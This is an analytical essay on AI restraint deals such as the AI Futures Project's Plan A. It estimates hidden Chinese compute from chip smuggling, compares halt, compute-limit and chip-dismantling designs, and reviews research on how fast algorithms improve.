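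These numbers cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's estimate of a hidden Chinese stock. The smuggled chips amount to about 3 percent of the world's compute, more than twice the top of the project's interval. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is about 1.3 percent. Smugglers moved an estimated 480,000 H100e in 2025 alone, about 2 percent of the world total, and Plan A gives China the same amount of time, one year, to prepare.

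*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) finds that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China this September. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, says that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to lead a campaign to acquire advanced chips, which included helping companies smuggle them. A government that signed a deal and meant to cheat would already have people with experience in getting restricted chips.

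Still, evading American export controls is much easier than evading joint inspection. Selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China, and American reporters found dozens of dealers offering them, some through online marketplaces. Smugglers only have to hide the chips until they arrive, because nobody in China is looking for them. Under a deal, the Chinese government would have promised to account for every large stock of chips, and foreign inspectors would have the right to check, so a covert project would have to stay hidden for as long as it ran.

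The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, who use them for their own business. A covert project would have to take chips from those buyers or compete with them for new ones. At the end of 2025, 500,000 H100e would have been about a quarter of China's AI compute, and companies would have noticed the loss. By 2029, China will presumably have far more chips, so the same number would be easier to spare.

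Finally, the AI Futures Project counts only the chips China could get without leaving unambiguous evidence, while Epoch AI's total includes chips that prosecutors and journalists already know about. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Discovering a shipment a year late is a failure for export controls, but it may be good enough for a deal, because the other side then knows that chips are missing and can demand to see them.

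The smuggling record therefore doesn't refute the 1.4 percent ceiling, but it does show that Plan A's estimate depends heavily on enforcement being "competent". If a deal began with enforcement like that of export controls so far, a hidden stock of 2 or 3 percent would be quite believable, which in the scenario's world is 4 to 6 million H100e.

All of this concerns China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the United States had far more. A covert American project would have a much larger stock of chips to draw on and wouldn't have to smuggle them in. Chinese negotiators would want an estimate of how much compute the United States could hide, and neither the smuggling record nor the AI Futures Project's interval provides one.

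### A tiny share can still train a very large model

A quarter of a percent of the world's compute sounds negligible, but 500,000 H100e could do a great deal. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a numerical precision that developers commonly use for training. Suppose the project gets 40 percent of that in practice, a fairly ordinary figure for a large run, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

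500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario. The hidden run would be about 85 times as large as GPT-4's, more than three times as large as Grok 4's, and 1,700 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

If the largest lawful training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they should now, in December 2026, be at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hidden run would be a third of that size. By the start of 2029, the same trend would put the frontier at about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, some 80 times the hidden run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a national project with 27 million H100e could reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is about three times as much per chip as in the calculation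 here, which shows roughly how uncertain such figures are.

Whether 500,000 H100e is too little depends on when the deal stops everyone else. A project of that size is badly outmatched by the frontier projected in Plan A for 2029. But if MIRI's treaty had frozen the frontier in late 2025, the project could repeat Grok 4's training run in a month and then train a larger model than any in lawful use. Even 10,000 H100e, the bottom of MIRI's range, could perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4 took and 35 times the treaty's limit.

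One reader of Larsen's suggestions estimated that the hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e could run at least 1.5 million human brains, on the rough assumption that each takes 10^15 operations a second. Nobody knows how to build an AI that uses chips that efficiently, but the comparison shows that the case for "too little compute" partly assumes AI methods will keep needing roughly as much compute as they do now.

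### More chips are faster and easier to find

A project with more chips would finish sooner but would also be easier to notice. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so half a million could draw up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would lower the figure, but a project of this size would still need a lot of electricity, equipment and staff for as long as it ran.

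Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a project with 500,000 H100e. If the project needs 18 years to finish, it has about a 15 percent chance of doing so undiscovered. A project with 1.5 million H100e needs only seven and a half years. Its chance would be 45 percent if it were no easier to find, but 7 percent if tripling the chips also tripled the yearly risk of discovery.

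The yearly risks are invented, and nobody has a good way of estimating them. But a project's slowness does little to help the other side unless someone keeps looking for it. If a deal's inspectors were thorough in the first year but complacent by the tenth, a small, slow project would have the time it needed.

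## The view that the answer depends on what the deal slows

Restraint deals differ in what they slow down, a difference missing from the first two views. Lawful developers can improve their AI by adding chips or by finding better methods, and a covert project can copy their methods much more easily than it can get their chips. A deal that slows chip production could therefore affect the covert project's chances quite differently from one that slows research, even if the most advanced declared AI improves at the same pace under both.

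This position comes from the debate over Plan A. Larsen has asked for detailed scenarios of several competing plans, including an indefinite halt and a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms. A reader has proposed dismantling the chip industry. Including Plan A, there are four designs to compare.

### Why Plan A grows by adding chips

Plan A's governments steer developers towards getting most of their improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, mainly because algorithms leak. Under Plan A's publication rule, nobody tries to contain new algorithms, so once someone discovers a new approach to AI, any covert project has it too, and no government can take it back. By contrast, a chip in an inspected data centre is useful only to whoever controls the data centre.

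Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter written by a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, explains that under the publication rule anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers can see, including training code, model designs and curves showing how performance improves with compute. Anyone could also run any experiment those researchers can run, though the weights would stay hidden from everybody. A covert project could learn from other people's failures as well as their successes, and save its few chips for questions that nobody had answered in public.

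Publishing less would help against a terrorist group but not much against a government that had signed the deal. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, lets the deal's designers choose who sees algorithmic secrets and after what delay. But inspectors need to see the research to police it, and they work for the governments that might cheat. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed restricting publication and posting Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly run it.

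Plan A therefore distinguishes between methods by how easily they spread. New model designs and better optimisation algorithms (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training) are easy to communicate. Other advances are hard to pass on:

- huge libraries of training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error;
- software that engineers design together with particular hardware;
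- algorithms that pay off only at large scale.

Regulators would push companies towards these whenever possible.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of a new algorithm depends heavily on the scale of training. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, switching to the transformer gave the same benefit as a sixfold increase in compute. At 10^17 FLOP, it gave the same benefit as a 28-fold increase. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which presents the paper behind those experiments, attributes most of the last decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more at larger scale.

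If the same pattern held at larger scales, a project with a hundredth of a lawful developer's compute would still get a sixfold gain from a method that gave the developer a 28-fold gain. These experiments were billions of times smaller than today's largest training runs, so the ratio may be very different at that scale. A covert project might still be large in absolute terms. With 500,000 H100e, it could use any method that helps at GPT-4's scale.

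Compulsory publication might itself push research in the direction Plan A is meant to push it. A reader of the announcement predicted that companies would either invest less in research or favour work that rivals couldn't exploit without proprietary data or hardware. Such work would be of little use to a covert project. But Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has accepted in an interview that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation rather than transparency alone.

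### Only chips and unleaked methods widen the lead

The earlier rule about relative speed can take leakage into account. Suppose lawful developers gain *g* factors of ten a year from more chips and *a* from better methods, all of which they publish. The covert project has a fixed stock of chips. It gains *o* a year from its own research, plus a share *f* of the benefit of the published methods. The gap then moves in the covert project's favor each year by:

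(*o* + *f* × *a*) − (*g* + *a*) = *o* − *g* − (1 − *f*) × *a*

If a method leaks completely, *f* is 1 and the method doesn't change the lead, because it helps both sides equally. The lawful side extends its lead only through chips and methods that the covert project can't use. Methods published under a deal that forbids lawful developers to use them are worse, because they speed up only the covert project.

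This illustration sets *o* at 0.1 in every design. That is one factor of ten in a decade, the lower end of what a Plan A author imagined for a covert project during a long halt. The actual value would depend on how many chips the project had hidden and how good its researchers were.

### A halt on training and research

Under a full halt, *g* and *a* are both close to zero, so the gap moves in the covert project's favor by the progress it makes on its own.

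The relative-pace argument is strongest for this design, but the covert project also gets the least help under it, because there are no new papers to copy. A research ban that cut *o* from 0.1 to 0.02 would turn a tenfold gain in ten years into a tenfold gain in fifty. That is much better for the lawful side, though the project would still be gaining.

How long the halt lasts depends on what would end it. Larsen's list of variants includes halts that might end with progress in alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), reliable lie detectors, or the enhancement of human intelligence. Lie detectors would help expose a covert project, so waiting for them makes some sense. Enhancement could take far longer. A participant in the Plan A discussion thought it almost impossible to substantially raise the whole world's intelligence within 30 years. Over 30 years, a covert project gaining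 0.1 orders of magnitude a year would improve its methods a thousandfold.

Plan A's supporters object to a halt mainly because they expect it to collapse. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they believe an agreement will last only if it keeps moving forward and gives people some sort of benefit.

### More compute, fewer new algorithms

Plan A has lawful compute growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then about 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

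In the early years, the covert project is very unlikely to keep up. With *g* at 0.7, the lawful side's lead grows by at least 0.6 factors of ten a year if both sides have the same published methods. But after 2034, the compute term is only about as large as the covert project's own gains. If lawful developers also published banned methods that gave the project another 0.1 a year, it would roughly match a lawful side whose compute was growing by 0.2.

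The formula also makes Plan A look too good in these later years, because it measures lawful developers' resources, not what they are allowed to build with them. From the mid-2030s, the deal holds AI at about the level of the best human experts while the supply of chips keeps growing. A covert project that kept improving its AI would catch up in capability even as it fell further behind in compute, because the lawful developers would have agreed not to use their enormous reserve of compute.

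Some people doubt that governments could slow algorithmic progress much. One reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training dataset that quietly made its model smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it discusses the paper with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The reader thought regulation might slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that the companies and countries most willing to skirt the rules would benefit most.

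If that's right, Plan A's lawful developers would advance faster than intended. Whether the covert project also gained would depend on how vague the papers were. It would be harder for the covert project to copy a method that companies hid from regulators, but if researchers spread the method by word of mouth, the project might learn it from them.

Plan A's growth also makes later cheating more rewarding. A hundredfold increase on the scenario's 2029 stock would bring the total to 20 billion H100e. If inspectors lost track of 0.1% of it, a cheater would have 20 million H100e, forty times the hidden stock that Plan A assumes in its covert-project branch. New chips therefore help the lawful side only as long as inspectors can account for almost all of them.

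### Davidson's dry tinder

The best-known criticism of this approach is Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which Forethought published in July 2026. Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures from which to study the fire. The fire represents a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs no extra chips, and the wood represents the compute that the deal allows everyone to build.

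Davidson estimates that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the extra compute; if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

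Software adds a second overhang. As the governments ban published algorithms they consider too dangerous, the banned methods accumulate, and anyone who breaks the deal can use them all at once. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that suppressing research also leaves easy discoveries unmade, and that a breakthrough would have a much larger effect after the world had spent years accumulating chips.

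The number of potential cheaters also grows. Plan A deliberately lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, and Davidson expects more and more companies and countries to acquire enough compute and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. A single secret explosion could produce superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared that a rival was about to start one would be tempted to go first.

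The cheat in Davidson's example could use declared chips in a data centre that inspectors visit, and would only have to hide what the chips were doing, rather than hide half a million chips in a warehouse. The argument that a covert project has too little compute therefore doesn't apply. A small hidden project could also do part of the work, by developing and testing the forbidden methods on its own chips before its government used them on a large declared cluster.

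Davidson's numbers for 2040 are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's interval for the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8 times. Applied in reverse to four tenfold increases, it gives a speed-up of 150 to 4,100 times, so a year of progress would take between two hours and two and a half days. Nobody estimated the relationship over such a large range, and something else would probably limit progress first.

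When Davidson's post appeared, a reader objected that some research steps take time however much compute is available. For example, an experiment might need a week to show whether an idea worked. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to find workarounds for almost every such delay immediately, with no time to test them.

Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting limits how much time extra compute can save. Suppose steps that more compute can't shorten take up 5 percent of the year, or 18 days. Speeding up everything else 25-fold cuts the total to 32 days, and speeding it up 625-fold cuts it to 19. The second hundredfold increase in compute then saves less than two weeks. This weakens the claim about a single day, but most of Davidson's worry remains, since an explosion that lasts three weeks is still far more dangerous than one that lasts a year.

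The cost of the overhang also depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But shortages of compute might prevent a software-driven explosion. In the forecasting model that Whitfill and colleagues use, for example, such an explosion can't happen. If so, Plan A's new data centres could make one possible.

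Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres to keep anyone from using the overhang. Davidson's main doubt is that governments would carry out the threat. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Both also have chips in storage, roughly in the old American-to-Chinese ratio of 80 to 8. Destroying both sides' working data centres would leave only the stored chips, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. If China punished an American breach this way, it would therefore put itself further behind. Both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and much of their robot industry, or the country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

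### Less compute, better algorithms

Davidson suggests the reverse of Plan A: ban new chip production and factory construction, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. A commenter on the announcement described a looser variant, "Plan A*", which heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithmic research continue as fast as the shortage allows. The commenter thought this alone could buy 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. A participant replied that it was one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Larsen agrees that a version based on limiting compute would have some benefits, including being easier to enforce.

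It is unclear how fast lawful developers would advance. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts current software progress at perhaps tenfold a year, and MIRI's draft treaty assumes about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate for catch-up progress. These estimates all describe a world where researchers have had more chips to experiment with every year. A cap on compute would slow progress, and Davidson proposes that governments slow it further.

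The drawback is that the lawful side's lead now depends on how much of its research leaks. With *g* at zero, it stays ahead only if (1 − *f*) × *a* is larger than *o*. Suppose its methods double in efficiency every year, so that *a* is 0.3, and the covert project manages 0.1 on its own. The lawful side then stays ahead as long as less than two-thirds of the benefit of its research leaks. If it goes more cautiously and gains only 0.15 a year, that limit falls to a third, and at 0.1 it falls to zero. Slower progress gives people more time to make AI safe, but it requires much better secrecy.

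Davidson concedes that software is likely to reach covert projects and proposes three remedies. Better information security would make research harder to steal. Governments could strongly favor algorithms that work only at large scale, so that a small project couldn't use them. Lawful developers could design their software and hardware to suit each other, so that the best software would run very badly on a covert project's machines.

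None of these would stop all leakage. Security conflicts with the openness that lets the parties check each other's research, and a government that inspects another's code could pass it to its own covert project. Scale-dependent algorithms should work better, but a cap that freezes lawful compute also stops the gap in scale between lawful and covert projects from growing. Matching software to hardware is hardest if the deal has stopped chip production, because the lawful data centres would contain the same chip models that a cheat had diverted before the deal. Developers could still tailor their software to very large clusters, which a project scattered across small sites wouldn't have.

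Plan A's approach may also be safer, because developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text. With less compute, they may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson calls this a big deal, but thinks developers will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe.

He isn't sure which approach is better but leans towards starting with software because it is easier to reverse. If governments find that they can't trust the new methods, they can build more data centres, though that takes a while. If they start by building data centres and find that they can't reliably detect or punish cheating, they have to persuade people to destroy very valuable property. But software leaks are hard to reverse too. Governments could stop publishing new methods after discovering a covert project,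 but the project would keep everything it had already learned.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

The reader who proposed dismantling the industry wanted the United States, its allies and China to destroy the machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for building those machines, as well as chips and factories. They would also disperse the teams who know how to run it all. Governments would then only have to make sure that nobody rebuilt these things, which the reader considered much easier than policing algorithms. If the deal failed, the reader expected that restoring the industry and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

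Destroying most AI chips would remove most of the overhang, but it would make any chips that escaped much more valuable. For this reason, one of Plan A's authors worried more about 100,000 hidden GPUs in this scenario than under Plan A. If each is an H100, they would make up one in 2,000 of the world's H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2029. Under Plan A, that share would fall to about one in 200,000 by 2033 and one in 20 million by 2040. If governments instead destroyed 99.9 percent of the 2029 stock, lawful users would have only about 200,000 H100e left, and the covert project would have half as much computing power as all of them combined.

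Even if half the hidden chips failed every five years, leaving 25,000 after ten years, the assumed algorithmic progress would multiply the project's effective compute by 2.5 to 25. The legally held chips would wear out too, and their owners might not be allowed to do research to make up for the loss.

The reader disagreed about which world is more vulnerable. Under Plan A, somebody who secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to seize a few percent of the giant data centres, move them out of reach of attack, and connect the AI to an economy already full of robots and drones. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, there would be little to seize. A covert project in that world could get ahead in AI more easily but would struggle to do much with its lead.

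### How the four designs compare

The last column assumes that the covert project gains 0.1 factors of ten a year from its own research, which is an invented figure. The column leaves out the disadvantage the project starts with.

| Design | Lawful side's yearly gain | What reaches the covert project | How the gap moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on training and research | Close to zero | Knowledge from before the deal, but few new methods | Towards the covert project by about 0.1 a year |
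| Plan A: more compute, fewer new algorithms | Compute grows fivefold a year to 2033, then 1.3-fold to twofold; a ceiling limits capability | Nearly all published methods, including banned ones, but few of the new chips | Strongly towards the lawful side until 2033; after that, the lawful lead in compute grows slowly at best while the project can catch up in capability |
| Limited compute, better algorithms | Whatever software progress the chip shortage and regulators allow | Most methods, except those that need large scale or special hardware | Towards the lawful side only if enough of its research stays out of the project's reach |
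| Dismantled chip supply chain | Zero or below, as chips wear out | Knowledge from before the deal, and perhaps some of the dispersed experts | Towards the covert project by about 0.1 a year, with far less lawful compute to overtake |

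## How fast algorithms improve without large amounts of computing power

The comparison of the four designs assumed that a covert project needs a decade to make its methods ten times as efficient. Nearly all published estimates of recent progress imply a faster pace. At the highest of the main estimates, sixtyfold a year, a tenfold gain would take less than seven months.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve disagree partly because the data is poor and partly because the estimates measure different things. A project with few chips and nobody ahead of it could match only some of the estimated rates.

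### Two ways to measure progress

Researchers can't observe the quality of an algorithm directly, so they infer it from how much compute different models needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two approaches. The simpler one picks a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI), and finds models that reached it with less and less training compute. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24, algorithms have become ten times as efficient in a year. The other approach fits an equation relating capability to compute and time to many models at once. This makes better use of scarce data but gives misleading estimates if the equation is wrong.

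MIRI's assumption of threefold progress a year comes from a study of the second kind, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the rate of progress runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

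The equation in that study treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result a lot in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Epoch AI's article, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

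Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with another problem, which is that a benchmark stops being informative once most models score close to 100 percent. They used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate *k*.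 The second gives a fourfold fall a year, and the third gives a twentyfold fall. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how fast frontier models would improve without more chips. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year while training compute was growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A developer whose training runs had stopped growing would therefore have improved at slightly more than half the speed, with a range of about a fifth to nine-tenths. This probably overstates how fast a covert project would improve, because the researchers who found those methods had more chips to experiment with every year.

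### Where sixtyfold a year comes from

Aaron Scher of MIRI used the simpler approach on models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold improvement a year, which Scher rounds to 60. The median slope gives 16-fold.

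A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks, and used about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, training efficiency would improve about fortyfold.

Rates of improvement at individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. At the level with the highest rate, the first model to qualify was xAI's Grok 3, trained with a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. The rate was so high because xAI had used more compute than it needed to, not because algorithms had improved tenfold in a week. A reader argued that such scattered results showed that the method was unreliable. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other suspect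 model and still got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold.

Scher's own forecast for the following year was a 20-fold improvement, lower than the headline figure, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored about 66 on the index after 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. As a test of the forecast, Scher predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The sceptical reader predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold improvement, and agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

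Part of the compute saved in training is used later, when the model runs. Newer models often "reason" at length before they answer, which gives them better scores from the same training but uses more compute each time. The smaller Qwen model cost more to run on the benchmarks than the larger one because it wrote much longer answers. This matters a good deal to a covert project, which would have to train and run its models on the same hidden chips.

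The compute needed to run a model has fallen more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate of about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. The estimate is based on the prices of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combines it with three estimates for training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

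Other sources give a similar spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold and warns that limits on compute would probably stop working if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of tenfold for all kinds of training together, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and says this guess might change from day to day.

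### Catching up is easier than leading

The highest of these rates are for catch-up progress, where a developer reproduces something that already exists. This is easier because someone has already shown that the capability is possible and has often published at least part of the method. The developer can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3 percent as much compute to train. That is about a thirtyfold gain when measured as algorithmic progress, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

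A covert project could do all of this while it was behind the old frontier. Once it passed a frozen frontier, it would have no better model to learn from and no rival whose success showed which line of research was worth pursuing. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities more cheaply but doesn't help them reach higher ones. Scher says the sixtyfold figure isn't an estimate of progress at the frontier.

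In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a large difference between the two kinds of progress. They compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each model's score came from training compute, from improvements shared by the whole field, and from its developer's own techniques.

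At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The training compute of the best model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic improvements were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Better methods did little to improve the best models, but they greatly reduced the compute that small models needed. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

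A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would be in that position. However, the data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common. These models improved a lot without a matching increase in training compute, and by one estimate the early gains from reasoning were about tenfold on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. So better methods alone can advance the frontier, at least when someone finds a new way to train models.

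### What improved when methods improved

Better data probably account for much of the progress. In a small experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) tested the effects of data and model design separately. They compared the design of GPT-2, from 2019, with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on with a carefully filtered dataset from 2025. The data made more difference than the design, but they call it naive to conclude from this that most of the period's progress was data engineering.

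*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, looks at a similar case. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000, and a small open project called nanochat now matches it for $73. The post guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down roughly as follows:

- sixfold from cheaper hardware;
- eightfold from better data;
- fivefold from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5-fold from software tuned to the machines.

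Excluding hardware, that is a hundredfold improvement in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The post estimates that the core algorithms alone, excluding the transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The post's author claims no expertise in training language models, but Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a comparable rate of 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed.

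A project that relied on better data would have other problems. It could store existing datasets before the deal. But AI companies now spend billions of dollars on new data, much of it from human experts, and a secret employer could hardly recruit experts on that scale. It could have its own models write training data instead, but that works best when the model writing the data is better than the one being trained, so it helps more with catching up than with getting ahead.

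### Two changes that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out where the gains came from. The transformer experiments described earlier come from this paper. The 2024 study had implied that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that number by testing the innovations directly.

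They began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the method for encoding word order or the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, because two improvements may fix the same weakness. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

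Adding generous estimates from other papers for things the researchers hadn't tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold at this small scale, still almost 300 times short of 22,000.

Their explanation is that some innovations help more as training runs get larger. Suppose that a model's error, above a minimum that no model can avoid, falls in proportion to *F*^(−*p*) with the old design and *F*^(−*q*) with the new one, where *F* is training compute. The old design then needs more compute to match the new one by a factor that grows as

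*F*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If *q* and *p* are equal, the new design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If *q* is larger, the saving grows with *F* even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grows with scale. They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017, and 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023, when large training runs took about 10^22 FLOP.

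The other change of this kind was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had favored larger models too heavily. In 2022, the research behind the Chinchilla model corrected this, and developers began to increase model size and data together. The mistake made little difference in small runs but mattered more as runs grew. By 2023, correcting it improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold.

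The smaller improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying this by the factors for the two changes that depend on scale gives a reconstructed gain of roughly 3,360-fold, which is most of the way to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, those two changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain.

Much of what looked like a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore have been a few old ones whose advantage grew as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers' efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as training runs get larger, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

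A covert project would already be using transformers, so it could expect only gains like those made since the transformer appeared. In the reconstruction, correcting the Kaplan mistake and making all the smaller improvements together produced about a tenfold gain. If developers made all those gains between 2017 and 2023, their methods improved by a little under 50 percent a year. Counted in factors of ten, that is a little over a third of the rate that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found.

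*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, a developer with fixed compute makes no more progress, however good its researchers are. The limit is clearly less strict in real AI development, but a covert project might still make easy gains early on and almost none later.

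The 88 percent figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments at no more than about 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the result to 100,000 times as much compute. They took their figures for data from other papers, didn't study post-training (the later stages that include learning to reason), and stopped at 2023. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the one they set out to explain. But they may have underestimated how much depends on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites later work in which the gain grows with compute and reaches sevenfold or more.

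If scale matters this much, Forethought argues, a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than people thought, and governments would have less need to restrict research. But it warns that the future may not resemble the past. Each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement possible, and researchers have had only a short time to look for those that work at the scale of today's largest runs. A covert project that could train at that scale might keep finding them for years after a deal had stopped everyone else.

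### Ideas are cheap to find and harder to prove

The experiments behind new methods have often been small. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute that went into the paper introducing each one. About half needed no more than eight H100s. About two-thirds needed fewer than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A quarter took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves.

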